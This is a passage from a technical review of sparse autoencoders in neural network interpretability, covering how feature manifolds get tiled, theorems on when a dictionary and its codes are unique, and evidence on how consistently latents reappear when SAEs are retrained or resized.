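Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a more general result about the L1 penalty. They considered a feature that can point in any direction within a $d$-dimensional subspace, always with the same strength $t$. If the dictionary contains $d$ perpendicular directions in that subspace, adding another direction between them strictly lowers the loss. This is because, on an input with large components along all $d$ directions, the penalty shrinks each component by $\lambda$, which leaves an error of length $\lambda\sqrt d$. A single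 latent pointing at the input would leave an error of only $\lambda$.

They argue that this continues until every possible input lies within an angle of roughly $\lambda/t$ of some latent, and that this takes a number of latents proportional to $(t/\lambda)^{d-1}$. The number of directions then depends largely on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$.

Tolerance for error has a similar effect if only one latent may be active at a time. Covering a circle in two dimensions to within 10% of its radius takes 32 latents, and covering the same circle to within 1% takes 315.

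These results depend on the assumption that a feature always has the same strength. Michaud and colleagues also trained SAEs on points whose distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, to represent features that vary in strength. The loss stopped improving at about $2d$ latents, one for the positive and one for the negative side of each dimension. They saw the same plateau with JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless its activation exceeds a learned threshold. They consider this arguably their most important observation, because features in real networks seem to vary in strength.

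A likely reason for the plateau is that the encoder cannot select a narrow arc at every strength. Suppose a latent is active when the component of the activation vector along its direction exceeds 0.9. At strength 1, it is active within about 26 degrees of its preferred orientation, and at strength 2, within 63 degrees. At strength 0.5, it is never active. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof avoids this difficulty because it fixes the strength and allows the best possible code for each input, whether or not an encoder could compute it, so the two results are compatible.

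The plateau may not apply to TopK SAEs, which Michaud and colleagues did not test. If the encoder adds no constants, doubling an activation vector doubles the encoder's output, so the same latents remain the largest. A TopK SAE could therefore select a narrow arc at any activation strength.

Even at the plateau, there are more latents than families. Curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond with widely varying strength, so the plateau may apply to them. A loop like the one in the ten-neuron example spans seven dimensions, so $2d$ would allow 14 latents for one family. This is only a rough guide, because the experiments used spheres that fill their subspace evenly.

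### Evidence from trained sparse autoencoders

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in the regime where tiling crowds out new features, because nobody knows the true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When feature strength varies, the loss plateaus early, which corresponds to a very large $\beta$.

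To estimate $\alpha$, they sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often each is active. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. The frequencies fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they took to mean an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their model defines frequency as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so a slope of −0.74 should mean $1+\alpha=0.74$, or $\alpha=-0.26$. This value is outside the range the model covers, and would be evidence against the harmful regime. Neither estimate is reliable, because the frequencies of latents match those of features only if tiling and similar effects are absent.

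They also made a more speculative estimate of $\alpha$ from how the loss of language models falls as the models grow, which gives 0.07 or 0.34 depending on the study. If $\beta$ is 0.05, both values fall in the harmful regime. The number of discovered features would grow as $N^{0.98}$ when $\alpha$ is 0.07, which is almost proportional to $N$, but only as $N^{0.78}$ when $\alpha$ is 0.34.

Heavy tiling should also leave many latents with nearly identical directions. In Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer, Michaud and colleagues found only 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined closely, the neighbour was always dead, meaning it never became active in over 250 million tokens. In an SAE with 7,680 latents trained on mixed3b of InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction of the latents were very similar to one another. These latents might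 tile families such as curves, or they might be exact duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to discourage.

The lack of near-identical directions in Gemma Scope is weak evidence against tiling. On a flat circle, neighbouring latents reach a cosine similarity of 0.97 only if there are at least 26 of them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that similarity of direction was a poor way to group latents in a language model. They took the three most relevant latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days of the week and temperature). Statistics of which latents are active together separated the three groups much more cleanly than direction did. They tested only nine latents, but the result agrees with the geometry, since latents on distant parts of a manifold can point in very different directions.

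The same researchers provide the most direct evidence that real SAEs use more latents than a manifold has dimensions. They trained five types of SAE, including L1, TopK and JumpReLU, on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. For each known manifold, they picked the latents that best reconstructed it, one at a time. On average, reconstruction kept improving well after they had picked more latents than the manifold has dimensions. On the manifold for years, many latents responded to a particular final digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. The number of these latents would depend on how the SAE happened to divide up the years.

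Dalili and Mahdavi give an example from GPT-2, an older language model. Earlier work had found clusters of 9 latents for days of the week, 16 for months and 10 for years, or 35 in total. An SAE that learns groups of directions represented all of these concepts with one group of six vectors. The researchers choose the group size in advance, so six is not a measured number of features. In the model's own activations, 14 dimensions were needed to account for 90% of the variation in these concepts, so a group of six can't contain all of it.

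Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models to estimate how quickly each layer's reconstruction error falls as the number of latents grows. They compared this rate with the geometry of the layer's activations, including their curvature and their intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a position locally. Geometry predicted the rate in both models, and explained differences between layers that depth alone could not reliably explain.

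This bears on the allocation model because $\beta$ reflects geometry and controls the loss only in the harmful regime. In the other regime, the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, which depends on how common the features are. We would therefore expect the results of Zaher and colleagues if tiling were using up many latents. But the results would also fit a benign explanation, that layers with more complex geometry have a different distribution of feature frequencies. The study can't settle the question because it measured reconstruction, not the number of features discovered, and most layers had only two dictionary sizes from which to estimate the rate.

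The later evidence makes it quite likely that tiling inflates counts of latents in language models. Researchers still don't know how much it reduces the discovery of other features. Measuring $D(N)$ directly would require a complete list of the network's true features, which is what they are using SAEs to find. There is less evidence of either effect in vision networks. The best evidence is the set of curve latents that Gorton found at many orientations, together with the very similar latents in mixed3b.

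### Choosing a count for a purpose

The number of orbits is usually the most useful count for describing what a network does. Olah and colleagues compare a family of copies to a function that is repeated throughout a program but that a programmer needs to understand only once. Counting a convolutional filter as one neuron already groups copies at different positions. They consider this a major advantage over neuroscience, where the same feature can have tens of thousands of copies. They hope that grouping rotated copies in the same way could make the early layers of vision networks about ten times simpler to understand. A description based on orbits should still list the members that are missing or connected differently from the rest.

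The number of dimensions matters more for editing a network. Suppose we want to remove all information about a curve from the ten-neuron layer. If the curve is at one neuron's preferred orientation, that neuron contributes only 1 of the activation vector's squared length of 2.5. Setting it to zero removes 40% of the squared length and leaves the neighbouring neurons active. Removing the five largest dimensions removes 99.9%, whichever of the ten orientations the curve has. To hide the curve's orientation but keep the information that a curve is present, a researcher can instead remove every wave except the constant one.

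To change a feature's value instead of removing it, a researcher also needs to know the shape of the manifold. Rotating a curve from 0 to 36 degrees changes the activations of six of the ten neurons together. Bhalla and colleagues warn that increasing one latent alone pushes the activation vector off the manifold, which may be why such edits often work badly. When they moved a language model's activations between the average positions for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

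An audit of coverage checks whether a dictionary has missed anything, and the number of latents can be a badly misleading measure of this. In the simulation, there were more than 30 times as many latents as discovered features. Counting orbits or manifolds is better, but it can miss gaps within a family. The ten curve neurons of InceptionV1 count as one family even though they cover some orientations poorly. An audit should therefore report how many families the dictionary contains and how much of each family's range its latents cover. Neither number can be used to detect a family that is missing altogether. Leask and colleagues combined SAEs of different sizes and found that smaller dictionaries do leave out information that larger ones contain.

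## When theory says a feature basis is unique

A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary and represents each activation vector with a code, the list $z$ of latent activations. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if any two training runs on unlimited data from the same source give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. If the runs produce dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ and codes $z$ and $z'$, there must be a matrix $\Pi$ that only reorders latents and flips signs, such that

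$$\lVert D-D'\Pi^{\mathsf T}\rVert\le\epsilon_D,\qquad \lVert z-\Pi z'\rVert\le\epsilon_z$$

for almost every input, with small $\epsilon_D$ and $\epsilon_z$.

The definition needs both conditions because two runs can learn the same dictionary and still produce different codes. For example, suppose a dictionary has three unit-length directions in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The directions at 0 and 120 degrees add up to the one at 60 degrees, so an encoder that may use up to two latents can represent an activation vector at 60 degrees with either the middle latent alone or the two outer ones.

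Agreement between runs doesn't show that they found the network's one true list of features. Two runs that disagree can't both have found it, but runs can also agree on a wrong answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them. Every run might then learn the same merged latent. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) adds that trying to recover true hidden variables assumes that such variables objectively exist and that the model can describe them. Nelson and colleagues chose agreement between runs because researchers can measure it without knowing the true features.

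### Why Gaussian sources have no axes

Statisticians faced this problem decades before it became important for neural networks. Factor analysis models measured variables as weighted sums of hidden Gaussian variables, and *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) describes its classic weakness, "factor rotation". Independent component analysis (ICA) uses a similar model, $x=As$, where the unknown matrix $A$ mixes independent hidden sources $s$ into the measurements $x$.

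Suppose there are two Gaussian sources with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(s_1,s_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. For any rotation $Q$, the rotated sources $Qs$ have exactly the same density. Since $As=(AQ^{\mathsf T})(Qs)$, the matrix $AQ^{\mathsf T}$ with sources $Qs$ explains the data as well as $A$ with sources $s$. More data can't help, because both explanations predict the same data.

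Other distributions do have preferred axes. If two independent sources each have a density proportional to $e^{-|s_i|}$, their joint density depends on $|s_1|+|s_2|$, the same sum of absolute values that the L1 penalty uses. Its contour lines are diamonds with their corners on the axes, and a rotation moves the corners. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) gives three conditions that together determine the sources up to order, sign and scale: the sources are independent, they are not Gaussian, and $A$ is square and invertible.

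An SAE for a family of rotated copies violates two of these conditions. It has more latents than the activation space has dimensions, and the copies are not independent, because a curve that activates one detector also tends to activate its neighbours. The uniqueness theorem for ICA therefore does not directly apply.

The rotation problem can also affect only some of the sources in a dataset. *How Many Separable Sources?* shows that when some sources are Gaussian and others are not, rotating the Gaussian sources among themselves leaves the likelihood unchanged and doesn't affect the others. By analogy, a network could have a unique direction for "dog snout" but no unique set of directions for curves.

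Xi and Bloem-Reddy study models in which different hidden values always produce different data. They prove that a transformation of the hidden variables is undetectable exactly when the model permits both the transformed distribution of those variables and the transformed map from them to the data. Restricting the distribution or the map can therefore remove an ambiguity. ICA restricts the distribution, while *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) restricts the map through assumptions about which sources influence which measurements. These assumptions remove the rotation ambiguity even for Gaussian sources.

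### A symmetry argument against a unique dictionary

Rotated copies can create the same kind of ambiguity in an SAE. The argument has four premises:

1. All orientations are equally common, so rotating every image leaves the distribution of images unchanged.
2. Rotating an image by $\theta$ applies an orthogonal map $\rho(\theta)$, which preserves lengths and angles, to its activation vector. The map rotates some subspace and leaves every direction perpendicular to it alone.
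3. The method sees only activation vectors.
4. Orientation is continuous, so $\theta$ can be any angle.

Suppose an SAE with encoder $E$ and dictionary $D$ has the lowest possible loss. Build a second one by rotating both parts:

$$D'=\rho D,\qquad E'(h)=E(\rho^{-1}h).$$

Leaving out the constants, which rotate in the same way, its reconstruction error on an activation vector $h$ is

$$\lVert h-D'E'(h)\rVert=\lVert\rho\,(\rho^{-1}h-D\,E(\rho^{-1}h))\rVert=\lVert\rho^{-1}h-D\,E(\rho^{-1}h)\rVert.$$

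The last step holds because $\rho$ preserves lengths. The new SAE therefore makes the same error on $h$ as the old one makes on $\rho^{-1}h$, and its code is also the same, and so equally sparse. Under the first two premises, $\rho^{-1}h$ is as common as $h$, so the two SAEs have the same average loss and both are optimal.

Because orientation is continuous, the new dictionary usually contains different directions from the old one. A small enough rotation moves each direction in the rotating subspace by less than the gap to its nearest neighbour, so the new dictionary can't be a reordering of the old one. For example, if eight latents are evenly spaced around a circle, rotating them by 10 degrees gives a different dictionary that is just as good, and only rotations by multiples of 45 degrees give back the same directions.

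An exact, finite set of copies does not have this problem. Suppose the activation vectors lie at only four points, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, all equally common. These data are symmetric under a quarter turn. Four latents pointing at the four points represent each point with a single activation of 1. Rotating this dictionary by a quarter turn only changes the order of the latents. After a 45-degree rotation, each point would need two activations of 0.707, which sum to 1.41, so the sparsity penalty rules that dictionary out. The ambiguity therefore comes from the patterns at orientations between the copies, however many copies there are.

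Even when the argument applies, many results don't depend on which dictionary comes out of training. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that a task remains well defined if it gives the same result for every equivalent solution. The subspace that contains a family, and the angle between two activation vectors within it, are the same for every rotated dictionary, but the orientation that latent 7 responds to most strongly depends on the dictionary.

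### How well the premises hold

Photographs contain more horizontal and vertical edges than diagonal ones, because horizons are level and tree trunks and buildings are upright. As a simple example, suppose the activation vectors lie on a circle of radius 1, with a density proportional to $1+0.2\cos4\theta$, so that horizontal and vertical orientations are 50% more common than diagonal ones. An SAE with four latents then reconstructs every vector with activations that add up to 1.256 on average if the latents lie along the axes, and 1.290 if they lie along the diagonals. Because the total is smaller along the axes, the uneven distribution fixes the angle of the dictionary.

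A finer dictionary is less sensitive to such unevenness. With eight evenly spaced latents and the same density, the average is 1.055 at every angle. Crowding the latents around the common orientations would tie the dictionary to the axes and could still reduce the loss, but by less than in a coarser dictionary.

The pixel grid also breaks rotational symmetry, because rotating an image by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees requires interpolation, which alters fine detail. If only quarter turns remain exact symmetries, an optimal dictionary has at most four rotated versions instead of infinitely many. If the dictionary is symmetric under quarter turns, those versions contain the same features in different orders.

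The premise that rotation acts as an orthogonal map has less evidence. Erdogan and Lucic's linear maps, which didn't have to be orthogonal, captured only part of the effect of a quarter turn in large pretrained encoders. A map that stretches some directions changes the reconstruction error, so the two SAEs no longer have the same loss.

The network's nonlinearities cause some of these departures, because they give a layer a privileged basis. In the simplified layer of ten curve neurons, for example, an orthogonal map would keep the inner product of two activation vectors constant as both curves turn together. For two curves 18 degrees apart, the inner product is 2.378 when one curve is at a neuron's preferred orientation, and 2.402 when both are 9 degrees from the nearest preferred orientation. The neurons' positions therefore change the inner product by only about 1%.

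The weights of later layers may pick out particular directions much more strongly. If the next layer takes input only from the ten curve neurons, each through its own weights, then those ten directions have a special role in the network's computation. A standard SAE is trained on activations alone, without these weights, so its dictionary may be ambiguous even if the network has preferred directions.

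None of the exact symmetries holds in a real network, so the lowest-loss dictionary may well be unique. But it is hard to find if its loss is only slightly lower than that of nearby dictionaries. If all angles have almost the same loss, the random starting weights and the order of the training data could easily determine which angle a run reaches. Hyvärinen describes a similar problem with ICA algorithms, which start from a random point and can get stuck in poor solutions. He recommends running them from many starting points and trusting the components that recur.

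### Conditions for a unique code

Sparsity removes many of the alternatives that rotation would otherwise allow, and mathematicians have worked out how sparse a code must be to be unique when the dictionary is already known. The simplest condition uses the dictionary's coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two of its directions:

$$\mu=\max_{i\ne j}|\langle d_i,d_j\rangle|.$$

No activation vector has two different codes with at most $k$ active latents if

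$$k<\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big).$$

The proof is short. If two such codes gave the same vector, their difference $w$ would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries and satisfy $Dw=0$. Let $w_i$ be the entry with the largest absolute value. Taking the inner product of $Dw=0$ with $d_i$ gives

$$w_i=-\sum_{j\ne i}w_j\langle d_i,d_j\rangle .$$

The sum has at most $2k-1$ nonzero terms, and none is larger than $\mu|w_i|$. It follows that $1\le(2k-1)\mu$, which contradicts the bound on $k$.

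Rotated copies do badly on this test because neighbouring orientations have similar directions. Five unit vectors at 36-degree steps in a plane have $\mu=\cos36^\circ=0.809$, and the bound is 1.118, so it guarantees uniqueness only for $k=1$. Uniqueness does fail at $k=2$, because any two of the five vectors span the plane, so every vector in the plane has several codes with two active latents. A vector at 50 degrees has six such codes even if all activations must be positive. Minimising the L1 penalty would select the pair at 36 and 72 degrees, which has the smallest sum of activations, but counting active latents doesn't distinguish between the six.

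The coherence bound can also be far too strict, because it depends only on the most similar pair of directions in the dictionary, which may never be active together. For 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine is around 0.19, so the bound guarantees unique codes for only about three active latents. SAEs of that size often have 40 active.

The restricted isometry property considers larger groups of directions. It requires that

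$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every code $z$ with at most a given number of active latents. If $\delta$ is small, any group of that size is nearly perpendicular. If $\delta<1$ for groups of $2k$ latents, the difference of two $k$-sparse codes cannot reconstruct to zero, and the codes are unique. The drawback is that nobody can check every group. With 4,096 latents, there are more than $10^{96}$ groups of 40.

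### Toward identifiable sparse autoencoders

These results apply to a known dictionary, but an SAE also has to learn the dictionary. Nelson and colleagues first prove that there is a dictionary for which any encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. They call this an impossibility theorem. For $k=2$, their construction uses two perpendicular directions, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and two directions between them, proportional to $e_1+\kappa e_2$ and $\kappa e_1+e_2$, with $0<\kappa<1$. Each pair spans the plane, so either can represent any vector in it.

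The theorem's name overstates its result, which is that one deliberately constructed dictionary has ambiguous codes, not that trained SAEs do. The theorem also allows negative activations, which the inner pair needs to represent $e_1$ but which ordinary ReLU and TopK SAEs exclude. It compares codes only by their number of active latents, whereas the L1 penalty could be lower for one code than the other. Still, it shows that retraining an SAE and comparing only the directions would be an incomplete test. A family of curves that packs many directions into few dimensions resembles the construction.

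Their positive theorem replaces the restricted isometry property with an approximate version that holds only for combinations of latents that occur in the data. Draw two inputs at random and take every latent that is active on either. The inequality must hold for that group, with $\delta<1$. The theorem needs three further conditions:

- **Low error.** Both SAEs must reconstruct almost every input accurately.
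- **Richness.** For each latent there must be two inputs that have that latent, and no other active latent, in common. Any two latents must also sometimes be active on separate inputs that share no latents.
- **Diversity.** The codes that use a given group of $k$ latents must vary in all $k$ dimensions.

If these conditions hold, the dictionaries and codes of the two SAEs match up to order and sign, and the remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. To prove this, Nelson and colleagues treat each group of active latents as a flat patch of activation space. Two accurate SAEs must have nearly the same patches, because they fit the same data. Two patches that share exactly one latent meet in a line along that latent's direction. The corresponding patches in the other SAE meet in almost the same line, so that SAE must contain a latent with almost the same direction.

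The theorem is consistent with the symmetry argument. On a perfectly uniform circle, rotated dictionaries are equally good, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail. If each point activates the two nearest latents, a pair of inputs can activate three or four latents in the same plane. These latents' directions are linearly dependent, so $\delta\ge1$.

More dimensions don't necessarily solve the problem. The ten-neuron family spans seven dimensions, but if a dictionary has one latent for the activation vector at each preferred orientation, four neighbouring latents require $\delta\approx1.9$. The diversity condition can also fail. Nelson and colleagues consider it pathological for $k$ latents to represent fewer than $k$ degrees of freedom, but an SAE does this when it uses three or four latents for a curve that varies only in orientation and strength. Tiled feature manifolds may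 therefore be the main case in which the guarantee doesn't apply.

Real SAEs also reconstruct much less accurately than the theorem requires. In the experiments, the activation vectors have length 1 and $k$ is 40, so the formula in the proof allows an error of at most roughly 0.01, even in the best case. A standard SAE trained on DINOv2 had a mean squared error of 0.217, which corresponds to a typical error length of 0.47. So the theorem shows what would make an SAE identifiable, but doesn't prove that any of the SAEs in the paper's experiments on real networks are.

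After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original diversity condition was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one. The computer check covers the main argument but not the step that derives its assumptions from the new condition. The check also showed that the second part of the richness condition is unnecessary.

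### What the identifiable SAE improves

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE based on the theory. AbsTopK keeps the $k$ values with the largest magnitude, whatever their sign, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. The identifiable SAE, or iSAE, adds a penalty for violating the isometry condition. iSAE-ME also replaces the single-step encoder with one that refines the code in five steps.

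They first tested these changes on synthetic data with 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions. They trained each SAE several times, matched the latents between runs, and measured the average cosine between matched directions. When the true directions were random, this similarity was 0.61 for TopK, 0.94 for AbsTopK and 0.999 for iSAE-ME. The overlap between the sets of active latents (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either) rose from 0.11 for TopK to 0.997 for iSAE-ME. When the true directions were clustered, iSAE-ME reached only 0.93 for similarity and 0.87 for overlap. Clustered directions are closer than random ones to families of rotated copies, although they have no rotational symmetry.

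The results on real activations are much less clear. The table compares runs on DINOv2 and on Pythia-160M, a small open language model.

| SAE | DINOv2: error | DINOv2: overlap | DINOv2: similarity | Pythia: error | Pythia: overlap | Pythia: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.217 | 0.519 | 0.836 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.524 | 0.862 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
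| iSAE | 0.237 | 0.585 | 0.846 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.356 | 0.807 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

On the vision model DINOv2, iSAE increases the overlap from 0.519 to 0.585, so two runs share about 30 of their 40 active latents instead of 27. The directions are hardly more similar, and the reconstruction is worse. On Pythia the gain is larger, but it comes from allowing negative activations, and adding the isometry penalty reduces the overlap. The five-step encoder, which was almost perfect on synthetic data, reconstructs real activations best but is the least consistent between runs.

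The isometry penalty makes the active directions less entangled. Nelson and colleagues measure this by how far the eigenvalues of the directions' matrix of inner products deviate from 1. On DINOv2, the score falls from 0.163 for TopK to 0.130 for iSAE, while 80 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. Greater stability did not make the Pythia SAEs clearly more useful. In a test of how well single latents or small groups detect known concepts, all four variants scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

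Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement comes largely from optimization, and they mention that the SAEs may also be too small. Both are plausible, since iSAE-ME has the lowest error and the least agreement. Tiled manifolds could also contribute, and the experiments do not separate the three explanations. One could test for tiling directly by training the same SAEs on synthetic data that contains rotating families and checking whether only the latents for those families change between runs.

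### Recovering the true latents

Agreement between runs still doesn't show that the dictionary is right. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, address recovery of the truth, and they start with the network rather than the SAE. They assume that a list of true latents $z$ generates each image, and that the probabilities of the labels depend on $W^*z$ for some matrix $W^*$. They then ask what a network with $m$ neurons in its final layer represents if training finds the best possible classifier. (Here "latents" means hidden causes of the data, not units of an SAE.)

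The answer depends on the rank $n'$ of $W^*$, which is the number of independent combinations of latents that matter for the labels. The part of the representation that affects the classification is a linear function of the latents if $m\ge n'$, but the best representation is generally nonlinear if $m<n'$. Even in the linear case, each neuron may respond to a mixture of latents. Zhou and Klindt identify two sets of conditions under which individual latents can be recovered.

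Each neuron represents exactly one latent when activations are non-negative, have a fixed variance and are encouraged to be small. There must also be as many neurons as latents, and the latents must be non-negative and independent within each class. In a simplified example, two independent latents each have a mean and standard deviation of 1, and a neuron computes $a_1z_1+a_2z_2$ with non-negative weights. Its variance is $a_1^2+a_2^2$, which is fixed at 1, and its mean activation is $a_1+a_2$. The mean is 1 if the neuron uses one latent and 1.41 if it mixes them equally. Encouraging small activations therefore discourages mixing, which is one reason a ReLU layer might favour the neuron axes.

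Their simulations agree with the theorem. Networks with and without a final ReLU recovered the latents almost perfectly up to a linear map, but neurons matched individual latents only when the network had the final ReLU and the latents were sparse and non-negative.

When the network compresses many latents into fewer dimensions, the latents are recoverable if they are sparse enough. The condition uses the spark of a matrix, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If at most $k$ latents are active at once and the spark is greater than $2k$, each representation has only one $k$-sparse explanation. Five directions in a plane have a spark of 3, because any three are dependent. The condition therefore allows only $k=1$, the same limit as the coherence bound.

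Zhou and Klindt found that unsupervised dictionary learning did not fully recover the latents, even though they are unique in theory. The correlation between true and recovered latents was about 0.86 with one active latent per input, and it fell as more became active. They also tested the theory's prediction that more interpretable neurons tend to have counterparts in other networks. The prediction held in all twelve comparisons between four vision models, including DINOv2. This supports the idea that different networks learn some of the same features, but shared training data and biases could produce the same correlation.

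Little about orientation follows from the theory. The coordinates $r\cos\theta$ and $r\sin\theta$ take negative values, and allowing negative latents substantially weakened the match between neurons and latents in Zhou and Klindt's tests. Ten separate curve strengths would be non-negative, but neighbouring ones rise and fall together. In either case, the theorems start from a given list of latents, so they can't determine whether a network's curves are ten latents or one angle. Zhou and Klindt leave latents that lie on manifolds to future work, and suggest that it may be a philosophical question whether a true sparse process generates the data.

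## What happens when the dictionary is retrained or resized

If a network had a canonical list of features and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recovered it, two SAEs with different random starting weights would learn the same latents in a different order. A larger SAE would keep the latents of a smaller one and add any that were missing. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on language models, so most of the evidence concerns SAEs in general rather than rotated copies of vision features.

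### Retraining on the same activations

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

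On one layer of Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, a language model about 50 times larger, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding latents or letting more of them be active at once reduced it, so larger SAEs don't seem to converge on the same latents.

Paulo and Belrose also trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, so the latents must differ greatly in how reproducible they are.

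Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. For each latent $i$ in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other $N=95$ SAEs that contained a similar direction:

$$\hat p_i=\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(d_i,\,d_j^{(s)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

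The average was about 0.75, so a typical pair of SAEs shared about three quarters of their latents. This is much higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, but the two studies used different networks and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder directions. They found that 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

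Unfinished training explains only part of the instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the number of active latents over a wider range. They trained three TopK SAEs at each setting on Pythia-70M, a still smaller model, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. The share of stable latents was 64% with 64 active latents, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256.

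The last figure partly reflects failed training, because 69% of the latents in those SAEs never became active. But even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. The layer has 512 dimensions, so the spark of the dictionary can't exceed 513, and codes can be unique only with at most 256 active latents. Sparsity therefore narrows down the solution very little in this setting.

In all three studies, the SAEs being compared were trained on the data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the SAEs' latents easier to match, so agreement could be lower if the order also changed.

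### Latents that don't reappear

A latent that appears in only one SAE can still look meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then scored how well the explanation predicted when the latent was active. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, above the average of 0.72, but its best match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

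Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights and found that explanations of some latents still received high scores. Most of those latents were unstable, however, while the SAEs for the trained network had a large group of stable latents. Reproducibility therefore depends on something GPT-2 acquires in training, which a test of interpretability alone could miss.

Unstable latents also contribute less to the reconstruction. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Switching off the stable latents still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more. Substrings, such as word fragments, appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable latents.

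Unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but the space they spanned was more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable latents and used them to approximate the unstable latents of a second SAE, which worked nearly as well as using the second SAE's own directions. They suggest that the SAEs often divide the same region of activation space differently.

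The region is large, though. The effective rank of the unstable latents, a measure of how many dimensions they substantially occupy, was 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. Even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. The result shows that unstable latents share some structure, but it does not identify small families of a few dimensions each, like those that rotated copies might form.

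Gerasimov and colleagues came closer to that case in a synthetic experiment, using a dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in generic directions and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the generic features almost every time, while the latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. So crowding many features into a plane is enough to make latents unstable, but the researchers caution that this may not cause every unstable latent in a real model.

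### How strict the matching rule is

A threshold of 0.7 accepts two directions as a match if they are up to 45.6 degrees apart. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are very unlikely to be that close. When Lim and colleagues rotated one of their dictionaries at random, none of its latents matched any latent in the other dictionary at this threshold. But the same threshold can be far too lenient for latents that cover a circle of orientations.

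The following illustrative calculation uses no data from a trained network. Suppose two SAEs each cover a circle in a plane with $n$ evenly spaced latents, but start at different angles. The latents in each SAE are $360^\circ/n$ apart, so each latent is at most half that, $180^\circ/n$, from the nearest latent in the other SAE. The lowest possible cosine between them is therefore $\cos(180^\circ/n)$. The last column gives the average cosine if the difference in starting angle is random.

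| Latents per SAE | Largest angle to a counterpart | Lowest cosine | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60° | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 11.25° | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With four or more latents, every latent has a match whatever the starting angles. A researcher would report that 100% of the latents were shared, even if each SAE had divided the orientations differently. The rotational ambiguity that theory predicts can therefore exist despite a high score. Raising the threshold helps only a little, because 16 latents would all still have matches at 0.98.

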